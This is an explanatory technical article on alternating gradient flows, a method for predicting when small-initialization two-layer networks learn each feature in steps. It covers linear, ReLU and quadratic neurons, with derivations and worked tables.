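# Alternating gradient flows and incremental feature learning in nonlinear two-layer networks

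## Two-layer networks, small initial weights and learning in steps

In incremental feature learning, a neural network's error stays nearly flat for a long stretch of training, drops sharply, then goes flat again. At each drop the network learns one more feature, meaning one more component of the target function, such as a direction in the input space or a frequency. The pattern is clearest in networks with a single hidden layer whose weights start very close to zero. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method of the same name, AGF, that predicts which feature the network learns next, when it does so and how far the error falls. Earlier exact results mostly covered linear networks, whose training equations can be solved by hand. The linear case is still the easiest one in which to see why the steps occur, and its limits explain why nonlinear networks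 need a different theory.

### The network, the loss and gradient flow

A two-layer network is a sum of H neurons:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_Hσ(w_H·x)

Here x is the input vector, wᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, and aᵢ is its output weight (a single number, or a vector if the network has several outputs). The activation function σ is applied to wᵢ·x. Three choices of σ matter for this subject, and all three equal zero at zero. With the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), a neuron outputs zero on half of the input space and responds linearly on the other half. With the quadratic activation, σ(z) = z², a neuron responds identically to x and −x. With the linear activation, σ(z) = z, the whole network computes a linear map however many neurons it has, but training is still nonlinear because the output depends on products of weights.

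Training lowers the squared loss

L = E[½‖y(x) − f(x)‖²],

where y(x) is the target and E is an average over the data. The factor ½ cancels the 2 that appears on differentiating. It also halves the height of every plateau in the loss curve, so one has to keep track of it when comparing predicted loss levels. The difference r(x) = y(x) − f(x) is the residual, the part of the target that the network has yet to learn.

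Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps against the gradient of the loss. As the steps become infinitely small, the weights follow a differential equation, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), which is gradient flow. For a single neuron with one output it reads

daᵢ/dt = E[r(x) σ(wᵢ·x)]
dwᵢ/dt = E[r(x) aᵢ σ′(wᵢ·x) x].

Each neuron's equations depend on the other neurons' weights only through the residual, so neurons influence one another only by changing what remains to be learned.

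### Why training starts slowly near zero

If every weight is zero, both right-hand sides vanish, because the equation for aᵢ contains σ(0) = 0 and the equation for wᵢ contains aᵢ = 0. The origin is therefore a critical point, and gradient flow that starts exactly there never leaves. It is usually a saddle, a point with zero gradient from which some direction leads downhill. For example, one linear neuron with a one-dimensional input of variance 1 and the target y = 2x has the loss ½(2 − aw)². Raising only a or only w from zero doesn't change the loss, because aw stays at zero. Raising both to a small ε lowers the loss by about 2ε².

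Close to this saddle the weights move at a speed proportional to their own size, so they grow exponentially. If α is the initialization scale, the typical size of the weights at the start, then the time to reach a size of order one grows like log(1/α), and making α a thousand times smaller adds only a fixed delay. A quadratic neuron takes far longer to escape because its output is a product of three weight factors, so its speed near zero scales with the square of its size and its escape time scales with 1/α. For α = 0.001, log(1/α) is about 7 and 1/α is 1,000. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, found the same difference between two-layer and deeper linear networks, with an escape time of order −log α for two layers and α^−(L−2) for L > 2 layers.

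The origin is one of many critical points. Kunin and colleagues divide the neurons into dormant ones, with weights near zero, and active ones, which have grown enough to affect the output. If the dormant neurons are exactly zero and the active ones are at a critical point of the smaller network they form, the full network is at a critical point too. H neurons can be divided this way in 2^H ways. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proves a general version of this result that also covers convolutional and attention layers. The best fit that one neuron can achieve remains a critical point in any wider network, and under mild conditions it is a saddle there if a better fit exists.

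This suggests that, when training starts from small weights, the flow stays near the origin for a while, escapes, settles close to a saddle where the network behaves as if it had one neuron, escapes again, and so on. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The loss plateaus while the flow is near each saddle.

### Small and large initial weights

Starting with large weights can avoid the plateaus, but the network then learns differently. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) described this lazy regime, in which the model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point. Many tiny weight changes together fit the data, and no single neuron has to turn towards a particular direction. They trained a ReLU network on data generated by a smaller one with three neurons. Training reached nearly zero loss from both small and large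 random weights, but the neurons found the three true directions when the weights started small and hardly moved when they started large. In a 100-dimensional version of the task, the error on new data grew with the initial scale. They also found that the convolutional networks common in computer vision performed worse when pushed into the lazy regime, so lazy training is unlikely to explain why such networks work.

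Jacot and colleagues described this contrast geometrically for linear networks. They let the width w grow and set the variance of the initial weights to w^−γ. If γ is below 1, the starting point lies very close to a global minimum of the loss and far from every saddle. If γ is above 1, it lies close to a saddle and far from every global minimum. At γ = 1, the mean-field regime, the two distances are comparable.

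In one matrix-completion test, a network had to recover a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 from 20% of its entries. Training from large weights produced matrices of almost full rank, with errors on the hidden entries about as large as those from guessing all zeros, or larger. Training from small weights brought that error towards zero, but it takes longer because the plateaus lengthen without limit as the starting weights shrink. AGF addresses this slow regime at fixed width, with α going to zero.

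### A linear network that learns in two steps

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved a linear case completely. When the inputs are whitened (their components are uncorrelated and have variance 1), the loss depends on the data only through the input-output correlation matrix E[y xᵀ], apart from a constant. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each of which pairs one input direction with one output direction. The strength of mode k is its singular value σₖ (the subscript distinguishes it from the activation function σ).

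Saxe and colleagues chose starting weights for which each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer. Mode k then reduces to two numbers: b, the weight from its input direction into the hidden layer, and a, the weight from there to its output direction. Their product sₖ = ab is the amount of the mode that the network has learned, and the loss is

L = ½(σ₁ − s₁)² + ½(σ₂ − s₂)² + …

plus whatever no linear map can fit. Gradient flow gives da/dt = b(σₖ − ab) and db/dt = a(σₖ − ab). The difference a² − b² never changes, so if a and b start equal they stay equal, and the product rule gives

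dsₖ/dt = 2sₖ(σₖ − sₖ).

This is the logistic equation, familiar from population growth. While sₖ is tiny it grows exponentially at the rate 2σₖ, and it levels off at σₖ. From a starting value s₀, the mode reaches half its final size at

t = ln(σₖ/s₀ − 1) / (2σₖ).

If a target has two modes, σ₁ = 2 and σ₂ = 1, and both start at s₀ = 0.000001, the first reaches half its final value at time 3.6 and the second at time 6.9.

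| Time | Learned part of mode σ₁ = 2 | Learned part of mode σ₂ = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.00005 | 2.49 |
| 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.998 | 0.00 |

The loss stays at 2.5 at first, falls to a plateau near 0.5, and then falls to zero. The stronger mode grows only twice as fast as the weaker one, but both grow exponentially for a long time, so the gap between them becomes large. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has reached about a thousandth of its final size.

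A smaller s₀ lengthens the wait before each drop in the loss but not the drop itself, since a mode takes about 2.2/σₖ units of time to go from 10% to 90% of its final size for any s₀. Suppose both layers start at scale α, so that s₀ = α², and we measure time in units of log(1/α). As α → 0, the two jumps approach times 1/σₖ, here 0.5 and 1, and the drops become vertical. This rescaled time, called accelerated time, makes the limit α → 0 meaningful. At any nonzero α, modes with close enough strengths do not produce separate steps. With strengths 1.1 and 1.0 and the same s₀, the half-way times are 6.3 and 6.9, too close for a visible plateau between them.

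The formula assumes that each mode starts with its own hidden direction, which is not the case in real training. Saxe and colleagues therefore simulated linear networks from small random weights, on 32 input patterns with 1,000 output values each, and the formula was close to the results. Zhang and colleagues give a reason for this. Near the origin, the part of each neuron's weights along mode k grows like e^(σₖt), so when the strongest mode reaches order one, the other parts are still of order α^(1−σ₂/σ₁). The weight matrices are then almost of rank one, as if the network had a single neuron.

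Jacot and colleagues proved that linear networks of two or three layers escape the origin in this way with probability 1, provided the largest singular value is unique. They left what happens after this escape as a conjecture, because although the flow comes arbitrarily close to the next saddle, it might arrive along an unlucky direction, and the randomness of the starting weights no longer rules that out.

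### Where the linear argument breaks down

Saxe and colleagues also trained a network with tanh activations on their task and found similar curves, but they warned that the agreement was "likely to be problem dependent". The calculation depends on two properties of linear networks that nonlinear networks generally lack. In a linear network, a single correlation matrix contains all the relevant information about the data, and the loss splits into a separate term for each mode.

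For a ReLU neuron, the relevant correlation depends on which training points activate it. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) write the force on neuron j as an average of residual times input over only the training points with wⱼ·x > 0. Neurons pointing in different directions can therefore respond to different subsets of the data, and a neuron's subset may change as it turns.

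For example, let x be a single number, distributed symmetrically around zero with variance 1, and let y = |x|. The correlation E[yx] is zero, so the linear theory predicts that the network will never learn anything. But a ReLU neuron with positive w is active only for x > 0, and these inputs contribute ½ to the correlation, so the neuron grows as a linear mode of strength ½ would. A neuron with negative w does the same for x < 0, and together the two neurons reproduce |x| exactly.

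The separation into modes also fails. The outputs of two ReLU neurons usually overlap, so when one neuron becomes active it changes the residual for the others, and neurons that had already settled may have to readjust. The sequence of steps therefore can't be determined from a list of strengths computed once from the data.

With quadratic neurons, the timing of the steps also depends on the random initial weights. Near zero, a quadratic neuron grows at a speed proportional to the square of its size, so a neuron that starts twice as large as another, in the same favourable direction, escapes in about half the time. For a ReLU or linear neuron, starting twice as large saves only a fixed amount of time, which is negligible compared with a long plateau. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the steps in linear networks to differences between directions in the data, and those in quadratic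 networks to differences between neurons at initialization.

Linear reasoning still applies in some cases. Hajjar and Chizat (2022), in *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks*, showed that if the target is odd, meaning y(−x) = −y(x), an infinitely wide ReLU network without bias terms evolves as a linear predictor. Smooth activations such as tanh are nearly linear close to zero, so a linear approximation describes how the network first leaves the origin, but it may describe little else. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that with a single output and a target that contains several features, the network leaves the origin once, with all the features growing together in fixed proportions. This happens because E[yx] is then a single vector and has only one mode, however many features the target has.

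### Two questions about the order of learning

In the linear example, the singular values determine the order of the steps. For nonlinear networks, AGF instead uses a quantity called utility, the average product of a dormant neuron's output and the residual. Each dormant neuron increases its utility by changing the direction of its weights while they are still small. This account has been proved for some networks, while for others there is a formula that simulations support.

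The other question is whether gradient flow acquires features in the same order in which a Bayesian posterior would come to favour them. The posterior weighs every setting of the weights by how well it accounts for the n samples seen so far. It favours a more complex solution only once the gain in fit outweighs the added complexity, so it comes to favour more features as n grows. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) made a related argument in terms of data compression. On a partly synthetic benchmark, they found that networks given more data moved through the same sequence of solutions as an optimal compressor. Gradient flow, however, acquires features over training time on a fixed problem, not as the amount of data increases, and its equations contain no term for the complexity of a solution.

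## How alternating gradient flows are derived

AGF replaces gradient flow with a simpler process. During a plateau, the dormant neurons turn and grow without affecting the output, and during a drop, the active neurons fit the target while the dormant ones stay at zero. Kunin and colleagues derive this process by examining the gradient near the critical points where training stalls.

Neuron i has weights θᵢ = (wᵢ, aᵢ) and output fᵢ(x; θᵢ) = aᵢσ(wᵢ·gᵢ(x)), where gᵢ(x) is the version of the input that the neuron receives. In an ordinary fully connected network, gᵢ(x) is x itself, but it can also be a single component of x. The starting weights are random and scaled so that the norm ‖θᵢ‖ is about α. The activation σ must satisfy σ(0) = 0.

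### Critical points with some neurons at zero

The full network is at a critical point whenever the dormant neurons are zero and the active ones are at a critical point of the smaller network they form. The dormant neurons have zero gradient, as they do at the origin, because their gradients contain the factors σ(0) and aᵢ, which are both zero. The ReLU has no well-defined slope at zero, but the factor aᵢ makes the product vanish whatever slope one assigns. Since the dormant neurons add nothing to the output, the active neurons have the same gradients as in the smaller network.

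Neurons that receive the same input are interchangeable, so several ways of splitting the neurons into active and dormant sets can give the same function. One split can also have several critical points. Kunin and colleagues then assume that the active neurons have reached a local minimum of their own loss, so only the dormant neurons can lead the flow away from the critical point.

The gradient flow equations for a neuron's input and output weights combine into

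dθᵢ/dt = ∇E[⟨fᵢ(x; θᵢ), r(x)⟩],

where the gradient is with respect to θᵢ and treats the residual r as fixed. The angle brackets stand for an ordinary product if the network has one output and a dot product if it has several. Near one of the critical points above, r depends almost entirely on the active neurons, since the dormant ones contribute next to nothing. Each dormant neuron therefore moves as if the other dormant neurons did not exist.

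### Utility

The quantity inside the gradient is the utility of a dormant neuron:

U(θ) = E[⟨f(x; θ), r(x)⟩], with r(x) computed from the active neurons alone.

A dormant neuron then follows dθ/dt = ∇U(θ), which is gradient ascent on its own utility U. Kumar and Haupt study almost the same function and call it the neural correlation function.

Utility also measures how much a small neuron can lower the loss. Adding a neuron with output f to a network with residual r changes the loss from E[½‖r‖²] to E[½‖r − f‖²], a change of

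−U(θ) + ½E[‖f‖²].

When f is tiny, the second term is far smaller than the first, so the loss falls whenever the utility is positive. Flipping the sign of the output weight flips the sign of the utility, so unless the utility is zero for every choice of weights, some choice makes it positive and the critical point is a saddle.

The speed of a dormant neuron depends on the order κ, the lowest power of the neuron's weights that appears in the utility near zero. A linear or ReLU neuron multiplies an output weight a by input weights w, so doubling all its weights quadruples its utility, and κ = 2. The utility of a quadratic neuron has two factors of w and one of a, so κ = 3.

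The order κ is a property of the utility, so it can change as the residual changes. Near zero, a tanh neuron is approximately a(w·x) − a(w·x)³/3. At the first saddle, the linear term usually dominates and κ = 2. If the active neurons later remove all correlation between the residual and the inputs, the linear term contributes nothing to the utility, and the cubic term gives κ = 4.

A neuron's parameters can be written as θ = ρu, where ρ is the norm of θ and u is a unit vector giving its direction. For ReLU, linear and quadratic neurons, U(ρu) = ρ^κ U(u) exactly. For smooth activations such as tanh, this holds approximately while ρ is small. The factor U(u) is the normalized utility, which depends only on the neuron's direction.

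### How the direction and the norm change

The norm grows at the rate given by the component of ∇U along u. A theorem of Euler's on functions that scale like a power states that θ·∇U(θ) = κU(θ), so

dρ/dt = κ ρ^(κ−1) U(u).

The rest of the gradient is perpendicular to u and turns the neuron. A given sideways push turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one, so one divides by ρ:

du/dt = ρ^(κ−2) P∇U(u),

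where P removes the component along u.

Kunin and colleagues compare the two powers of ρ. Suppose ρ = 0.0001. For κ = 2, the direction changes at a speed of order one and the norm at a speed of order 0.0001. For κ = 3, the speeds are of order 0.0001 and 0.00000001. In both cases the norm changes only ρ times as fast as the direction, so the direction settles while the neuron is still small. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly observed in 2018 that neurons in ReLU networks turn before they grow.

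The residual r stays nearly constant in the meantime because a neuron's output scales like ρ^κ. At a norm of ρ = 0.0001, the output is of order 10⁻⁸ for κ = 2 and 10⁻¹² for κ = 3. Even at ρ = 0.1, it is of order 0.01 for κ = 2 and 0.001 for κ = 3. Treating r as fixed is therefore a good approximation for almost the whole plateau.

While r is fixed, the normalized utility can only rise, because

dU(u)/dt = ρ^(κ−2) ‖P∇U(u)‖²,

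which is never negative. A neuron that starts with negative utility first shrinks, and it grows only if it turns far enough for its utility to become positive. Each neuron climbs towards a local maximum that it can reach from its starting direction, which need not be the highest one.

The separation is narrower than the comparison of speeds suggests, since the norm changes slowly in absolute terms partly because it is small. Its relative growth rate, (1/ρ)dρ/dt = κρ^(κ−2)U(u), contains the same power of ρ as the turning speed, so a neuron needs about as long to double its norm as to turn appreciably. For κ = 2, growing from 0.0001 to 1 takes about 13 doublings of equal length, and the direction settles during the first few. For κ = 3, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes up half of the plateau and the direction has much less time to settle before the plateau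 ends.

### Accumulated utility and the jump time

The approximation breaks down when the first dormant neuron grows large enough to affect the residual. Kunin and colleagues place this point at norm 1 and calculate when each dormant neuron would get there. For κ = 2 the norm equation becomes d(ln ρ)/dt = 2U(u). For κ > 2 it becomes d(ρ^(2−κ))/dt = −(κ−2)κU(u). In both cases the only quantity that has to be added up over time is κU(u), so they define the accumulated utility

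S(t) = ∫₀ᵗ κU(u(s)) ds.

With ρ₀ for the starting norm, the solutions are

ρ(t) = ρ₀ e^(S(t)) for κ = 2,
ρ(t) = [ρ₀^(2−κ) − (κ−2)S(t)]^(−1/(κ−2)) for κ > 2.

Setting ρ = 1 gives the threshold c that the accumulated utility must reach:

c = ln(1/ρ₀) for κ = 2,
c = (ρ₀^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ−2) for κ > 2.

The second expression tends to the first as κ approaches 2. A neuron's jump time τ is the first time at which S(t) = c. The neuron with the smallest jump time becomes active.

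Suppose a neuron starts at norm 0.0001 and has a constant normalized utility of 0.5. For κ = 2, S(t) = t and c = ln(10,000), so the neuron jumps at t = 9.2. For κ = 3, S(t) = 1.5t and c = 9,999, so it jumps at t = 6,666.

| Norm of the neuron | Time reached, κ = 2 | Time reached, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0002 | 0.7 | 3,333 |
| 0.001 | 2.3 | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 6,600 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 6,660 |
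| 1 | 9.2 | 6,666 |

The cut-off of 1 is a convention. Lowering it to 0.1 would barely change the jump time for κ = 3, from 6,666 to 6,660, but would reduce it from 9.2 to 6.9 for κ = 2. The shift for κ = 2 becomes negligible only very slowly as the starting weights shrink. At a starting norm of 10⁻⁸, it is still 2.3 out of 18.4.

In general the utility rises as the neuron turns, and S(t) may be hard to calculate. When it is, Kunin and colleagues use a lower bound on the jump time. If U* is the largest value the normalized utility can take, S(t) is at most κU*t, so the jump time is at least c/(κU*). The bound is exact for a neuron that points in the best direction from the start.

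### Accelerated time

In the linear example, accelerated time was training time in units of log(1/α). For general κ, Kunin and colleagues multiply the speed of gradient flow by a learning rate η and set η to the average of c over the random starting weights. A learning rate changes how fast the weights move along their path but not the path. In this accelerated time, the threshold for S becomes c/η, which is 1 on average.

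As α → 0, the thresholds of all neurons approach 1 for κ = 2 but stay spread out for κ = 3, which is why the starting norms of quadratic neurons affect the timing of the steps.

With a constant utility and a threshold of 1, a neuron jumps at accelerated time 1/(κU), which is 1 for κ = 2 and 0.67 for κ = 3 in the example above. This agrees with the exact solution for linear networks, where a mode of strength σₖ has utility σₖaw. The largest value of this utility on the unit sphere is σₖ/2, so the jump comes at 1/σₖ, as in the two-mode example of the previous section.

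A neuron with high utility jumps early, but its jump need not lower the loss by much. Suppose two linear neurons each receive one of two uncorrelated inputs. The first input has variance 4, and the target depends on it with coefficient 0.5. The second has variance 1 and coefficient 1.5. Their correlations with the target are 2 and 1.5, so the first neuron jumps at accelerated time 0.5 and the second at 0.67. The first jump lowers the loss by 0.5 and the second by 1.125. The smaller improvement comes first because utility grows with the scale of the input, while the achievable loss drop does not.

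### The algorithm step by step

AGF repeats these calculations in a loop, which Kunin (2025) describes in conference slides. At the start, every neuron is in the dormant set, the active set is empty and the residual equals the target.

1. **Utility maximization.** Each dormant neuron changes direction on the unit sphere by following du/dt, with the residual fixed. AGF adds up the utility of each neuron along the way.
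2. **Activation.** The neuron with the smallest jump time moves to the active set. AGF records the directions and norms of the remaining dormant neurons at that moment, and they start the next round from there.
3. **Cost minimization.** The active neurons follow gradient flow on the loss together until they converge, with the dormant neurons held at zero. Neurons that were already active start from their previous positions, and the new one starts from the direction it reached in step 1.
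4. **New residual.** AGF recomputes the residual from the active neurons, which changes the utility of every dormant neuron. Any active neuron that has collapsed to the origin returns to the dormant set.
5. **Stopping.** The loop ends when no dormant neurons remain or when the network is at a local minimum of the loss.

The slides give r(x) = 0 as the second stopping condition, which is stricter than requiring a local minimum. A network that cannot represent the target exactly, or that trains on noisy data, never reaches a zero residual, so the local minimum condition applies instead.

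The loop outputs a list of jump times and loss levels. For example, let x be a single number, distributed symmetrically around zero with variance 1, and let the target be 2x for positive x and |x| for negative x. The network has two ReLU neurons with positive output weights, the first with w > 0 and the second with w < 0.

In the first round, the residual is the target itself. Inputs on each side of zero contribute ½ to the variance, so the first neuron has utility aw, which is at most ½, and the second has utility a|w|/2, which is at most ¼. Their accumulated utilities grow at rates of 1 and ½, so the first neuron reaches the threshold first, at accelerated time 1. Cost minimization then fits the positive side exactly, and the loss falls from 1.25 to 0.25.

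In the second round the residual is zero for positive x and unchanged for negative x. The second neuron has accumulated 0.5 units of utility and still gains ½ per unit of time, so it jumps at time 2 and the loss falls to zero. In ordinary time, with α = 0.0001, the jumps come at about 9.2 and 18.4.

The two neurons here respond to separate inputs. If their inputs overlapped, the first jump would change the second neuron's utility. If that utility had fallen from ¼ to ⅛, the second neuron would have needed two more units of time and jumped at time 3.

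Because accumulated utility carries over between rounds, the next neuron to activate isn't always the one with the highest current utility. Take two dormant neurons with κ = 2 just after a jump. The first has accumulated 0.9 and has a current utility of 0.1, so it needs 0.5 more units of time to activate. The second has accumulated 0.2 and has a current utility of 0.5, so it needs 0.8. The first activates next, although the second matches the residual five times as well.

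Suppose the ReLU example has a third neuron, also with w > 0 and a positive output weight, that approaches the threshold at almost the same moment as the first. In AGF, once the first neuron has fitted the positive side, the third has zero utility. More generally, an active neuron at a critical point has zero gradient, so by Euler's theorem its utility with respect to the current residual is zero. The same holds for any dormant neuron that receives the same input and points in the same direction. In real training, both neurons would grow together and share the slope of 2. The function and the loss are the same in this example, but AGF simplifies which neurons contribute to the function.

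### How an active neuron becomes dormant again

A neuron that activates early sometimes fits part of the target that a later neuron fits better. Once the later neuron activates, the best fit may need less of the early neuron or none of it. Whether the early neuron can return to the origin depends on a quantity that gradient flow conserves.

If the activation scales like the power κ−1 of its input, then σ′(z)z = (κ−1)σ(z). Inserting this into the gradient flow equations shows that ‖w‖² changes exactly κ−1 times as fast as ‖a‖². The difference

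q = (κ−1)‖a‖² − ‖w‖²

therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. From this, Kunin and colleagues derive the bound that ‖θ‖² can never fall below the larger of −q and q/(κ−1).

A ReLU neuron that starts with a = 2 and ‖w‖ = 1 has q = 3, so its norm never falls below √3 ≈ 1.7 and it never becomes dormant. If all weights start at scale α, q is of order α², and the bound allows the neuron to shrink back to about its initial size.

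The same conservation law restricts how a neuron can reverse the sign of its contribution. With a single output, the output weight a can change sign only by passing through zero. When a = 0, ‖w‖² equals −q, which is tiny, so all the neuron's weights are close to zero. The neuron is therefore dormant in AGF, and it has to accumulate utility again before it can become active with the opposite sign.

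### Why the starting direction still matters when κ = 3

In an appendix, Kunin and colleagues calculate how long a dormant neuron takes to align in accelerated time. They first prove that if θ(t) solves the equations for the direction and the norm from the starting point θ₀, then αθ(α^(κ−2)t) solves them from αθ₀. A neuron that starts closer to zero therefore passes through the same sequence of directions but takes α^(2−κ) times as long.

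For κ = 2 this factor is 1, so alignment takes a fixed amount of ordinary time however small α is. Accelerated time divides ordinary time by about ln(1/α), so alignment becomes instantaneous as α → 0. For κ = 3, alignment takes 1/α times longer, but the plateau also lasts about 1/α times longer, so alignment takes up a share of the plateau that does not vanish as α shrinks.

The formula printed for this comparison appears to contain an error. It defines the speed of alignment in accelerated time as c divided by α^(κ−2). For κ = 3 that would be 1/α², which goes to infinity as α → 0 and would make alignment instantaneous. The right expression is c multiplied by α^(κ−2), because accelerated time multiplies every speed by η, which is about c, and the speed of alignment in ordinary time is proportional to α^(κ−2). This product is ln(1/α) for κ = 2 and 1 for κ = 3, as Kunin and colleagues state,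 so the error doesn't affect their conclusion.

A neuron with a single input weight shows the size of the effect. Let the utility be aw for a linear neuron (κ = 2) and aw² for a quadratic one (κ = 3), and start each at norm 0.0001. One copy starts in the best direction. The other starts with a equal to −0.5 times the norm and w equal to 0.87 times the norm, so that its utility is negative at first. Solving the equations exactly gives these jump times in ordinary time:

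| Starting direction | Linear neuron, κ = 2 | Quadratic neuron, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best direction | 9.2 | 8,660 |
| Negative output weight | 10.6 | 35,700 |

The bad start delays the linear neuron by a fixed 1.35 units of time, which becomes negligible relative to the plateau as α → 0. The quadratic neuron takes about four times as long to jump, and this ratio stays the same for smaller α. A starting direction can therefore change the order in which the network learns features. Suppose two quadratic neurons each receive an independent input, and the second input has half the correlation with the target. If the second neuron starts in the best direction and the first has the bad start, the second jumps at about 17,300 and the first at 35,700, so the network learns the weaker feature first.

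Such reversals should be rarer in wide networks, where some neuron probably starts in a good position for the strongest feature. AGF can still handle them because it tracks each neuron's direction and norm. But for κ = 3, AGF has to start from the same random weights as the network whose training it is meant to predict. The lower bound c/(κU*) can also be far too early for an individual neuron.

Even for κ = 2, instantaneous alignment holds only for almost all starting directions, and after the first round the dormant neurons don't start from random directions. A neuron that had turned towards the feature just learned may now point almost exactly along an active neuron. The gradient of its new utility is zero at the active neuron's direction, so the dormant neuron turns away slowly. This delay can grow like ln(1/α), in which case it takes a finite, nonzero amount of accelerated time.

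### What the derivation assumes without proof

Kunin and colleagues are motivated by a 2011 theorem of Yuri Bakhtin about smooth dynamical systems that start at a critical point and receive vanishingly small random noise. After a suitable rescaling of time, the system's path converges to a process that stays at one critical point, jumps instantaneously to another, and so on. This resembles saddle-to-saddle dynamics and makes that picture plausible for gradient flow, but doesn't prove it, because gradient flow doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. Gradient flow starts near a critical point rather than at one, and its only randomness is in the initial weights, so no further noise pushes it away from later saddles. A ReLU network also isn't smooth.

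Deriving AGF from gradient flow requires further assumptions. The active neurons must finish converging before the next neuron activates, and they must stay at their minimum while the dormant neurons grow. The flow must also leave each saddle along the path of the first neuron to reach its threshold, although several may reach theirs at nearly the same time.

Kunin and colleagues state that there is no general proof yet that gradient flow converges to AGF as α → 0, and that it may not always do so. Kunin calls AGF an ansatz, an assumed form for the solution that one then has to justify.

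Simulations can support the claim but not easily settle it, because both α and the step size of gradient descent have to be close to zero. For κ = 2 the errors in the jump times shrink only like 1/ln(1/α), so halving the errors at α = 0.0001 requires α = 0.00000001. On natural data the loss often has no visible steps even when the initial weights are very small. Kunin and colleagues found this with a two-layer ReLU network on a subset of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. They suggest that many neurons may reach their thresholds in quick succession, so that the cost minimization phases overlap and the loss curve looks smooth. This would be consistent with the mechanism behind AGF but would violate the assumption that each phase ends before the next begins.

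## Linear models: a proof, a conjecture and a simulation check

When the activations are linear, one can work out most of AGF by hand, because the utility has a simple maximum and the cost minimization step has a known solution. Kunin and colleagues do this for three models. They prove that AGF gives the correct limit of gradient flow for diagonal linear networks, conjecture the limit for fully connected linear networks, and compare AGF with simulated training for a linear attention model.

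### Diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network is a linear regression in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Neuron i receives only the input xᵢ, so each feature is a single input variable. The loss is convex in β but not in the weights, and the origin is a saddle, as in other two-layer networks.

Let Gᵢ = −∂L/∂βᵢ, which equals the average product of xᵢ and the residual. The utility of neuron i is uᵢvᵢGᵢ, so κ = 2. On the unit circle, |uᵢvᵢ| ≤ ½, so the largest normalized utility is U* = |Gᵢ|/2. A neuron reaches this maximum when its two weights have equal magnitude and their product has the same sign as Gᵢ.

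Kunin and colleagues take their starting weights from Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*. Each uᵢ starts at √2α and each vᵢ at zero, so every coefficient starts at zero and every neuron starts in a direction of zero utility. While the residual is fixed, the normalized utility U obeys

dU/dt = 4η(U*² − U²),

where t is accelerated time and η = ln(1/(√2α)). The solution U = U* tanh(4ηU*t) climbs from zero and levels off at U*. Integrating 2U gives the accumulated utility in the first round:

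S(t) = (1/2η) ln cosh(2η|Gᵢ|t).

The function ln cosh(z) is close to z²/2 when z is small and to |z| − ln 2 when z is large. The accumulated utility therefore rises slowly while the neuron turns, then linearly at rate |Gᵢ|. Turning delays the neuron by about ln 2/(2η|Gᵢ|). With |Gᵢ| = 1, it reaches the threshold of 1 at time 1.04 for α = 0.0001 and at 1.02 for α = 10⁻⁸. As α → 0, the delay vanishes and the jump time approaches 1/|Gᵢ|.

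In later rounds, an extra term inside the cosh accounts for the utility that the neuron has already accumulated. The sign of this term depends on whether Gᵢ still has the same sign as uᵢvᵢ. If the last jump reversed Gᵢ, the neuron first has to undo its earlier growth, so S falls to zero before it rises again. For example, suppose a neuron has accumulated 0.6 when Gᵢ changes from 1 to −1. In the limit it returns to zero 0.6 units of time later, and reaches the threshold with a negative coefficient after 1.6 units. In general, S tends to the absolute value of the running integral

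sᵢ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ Gᵢ dt′.

### Pesme and Flammarion's algorithm

Pesme and Flammarion had already arrived at the same integral without using utilities. Gradient flow conserves uᵢ² − vᵢ² = 2α², and this makes it possible to solve for the coefficient directly:

βᵢ = α² sinh(2 ln(1/α) sᵢ).

For small α its size is about ½α^(2−2|sᵢ|), so it vanishes in the limit as long as |sᵢ| is below 1. Since the coefficients stay bounded, sᵢ can never leave the interval from −1 to 1. A coefficient can be positive only while sᵢ = 1 and negative only while sᵢ = −1. These conditions determine the whole sequence of saddles:

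1. At a saddle every Gᵢ is constant, so each sᵢ changes at a constant rate.
2. The flow leaves the saddle when some sᵢ that was moving reaches 1 or −1.
3. It jumps to the point that minimizes the loss among all β with βᵢ ≥ 0 where sᵢ = 1, βᵢ ≤ 0 where sᵢ = −1, and βᵢ = 0 elsewhere.
4. The procedure stops when every Gᵢ is zero.

Pesme and Flammarion illustrate the algorithm with target coefficients (−0.2, 2) and two correlated inputs. Inputs with mean squares 1 and 0.1 and mean product 0.2 reproduce the saddles in their example. With these values, G = (0.2, 0.16) at the origin, and the algorithm gives the following sequence.

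| Accelerated time | Coefficients (β₁, β₂) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | (0, 0) | 0.140 |
| 5 to 6.7 | (0.2, 0) | 0.120 |
| 6.7 to 23.3 | (0, 1.6) | 0.012 |
| after 23.3 | (−0.2, 2) | 0 |

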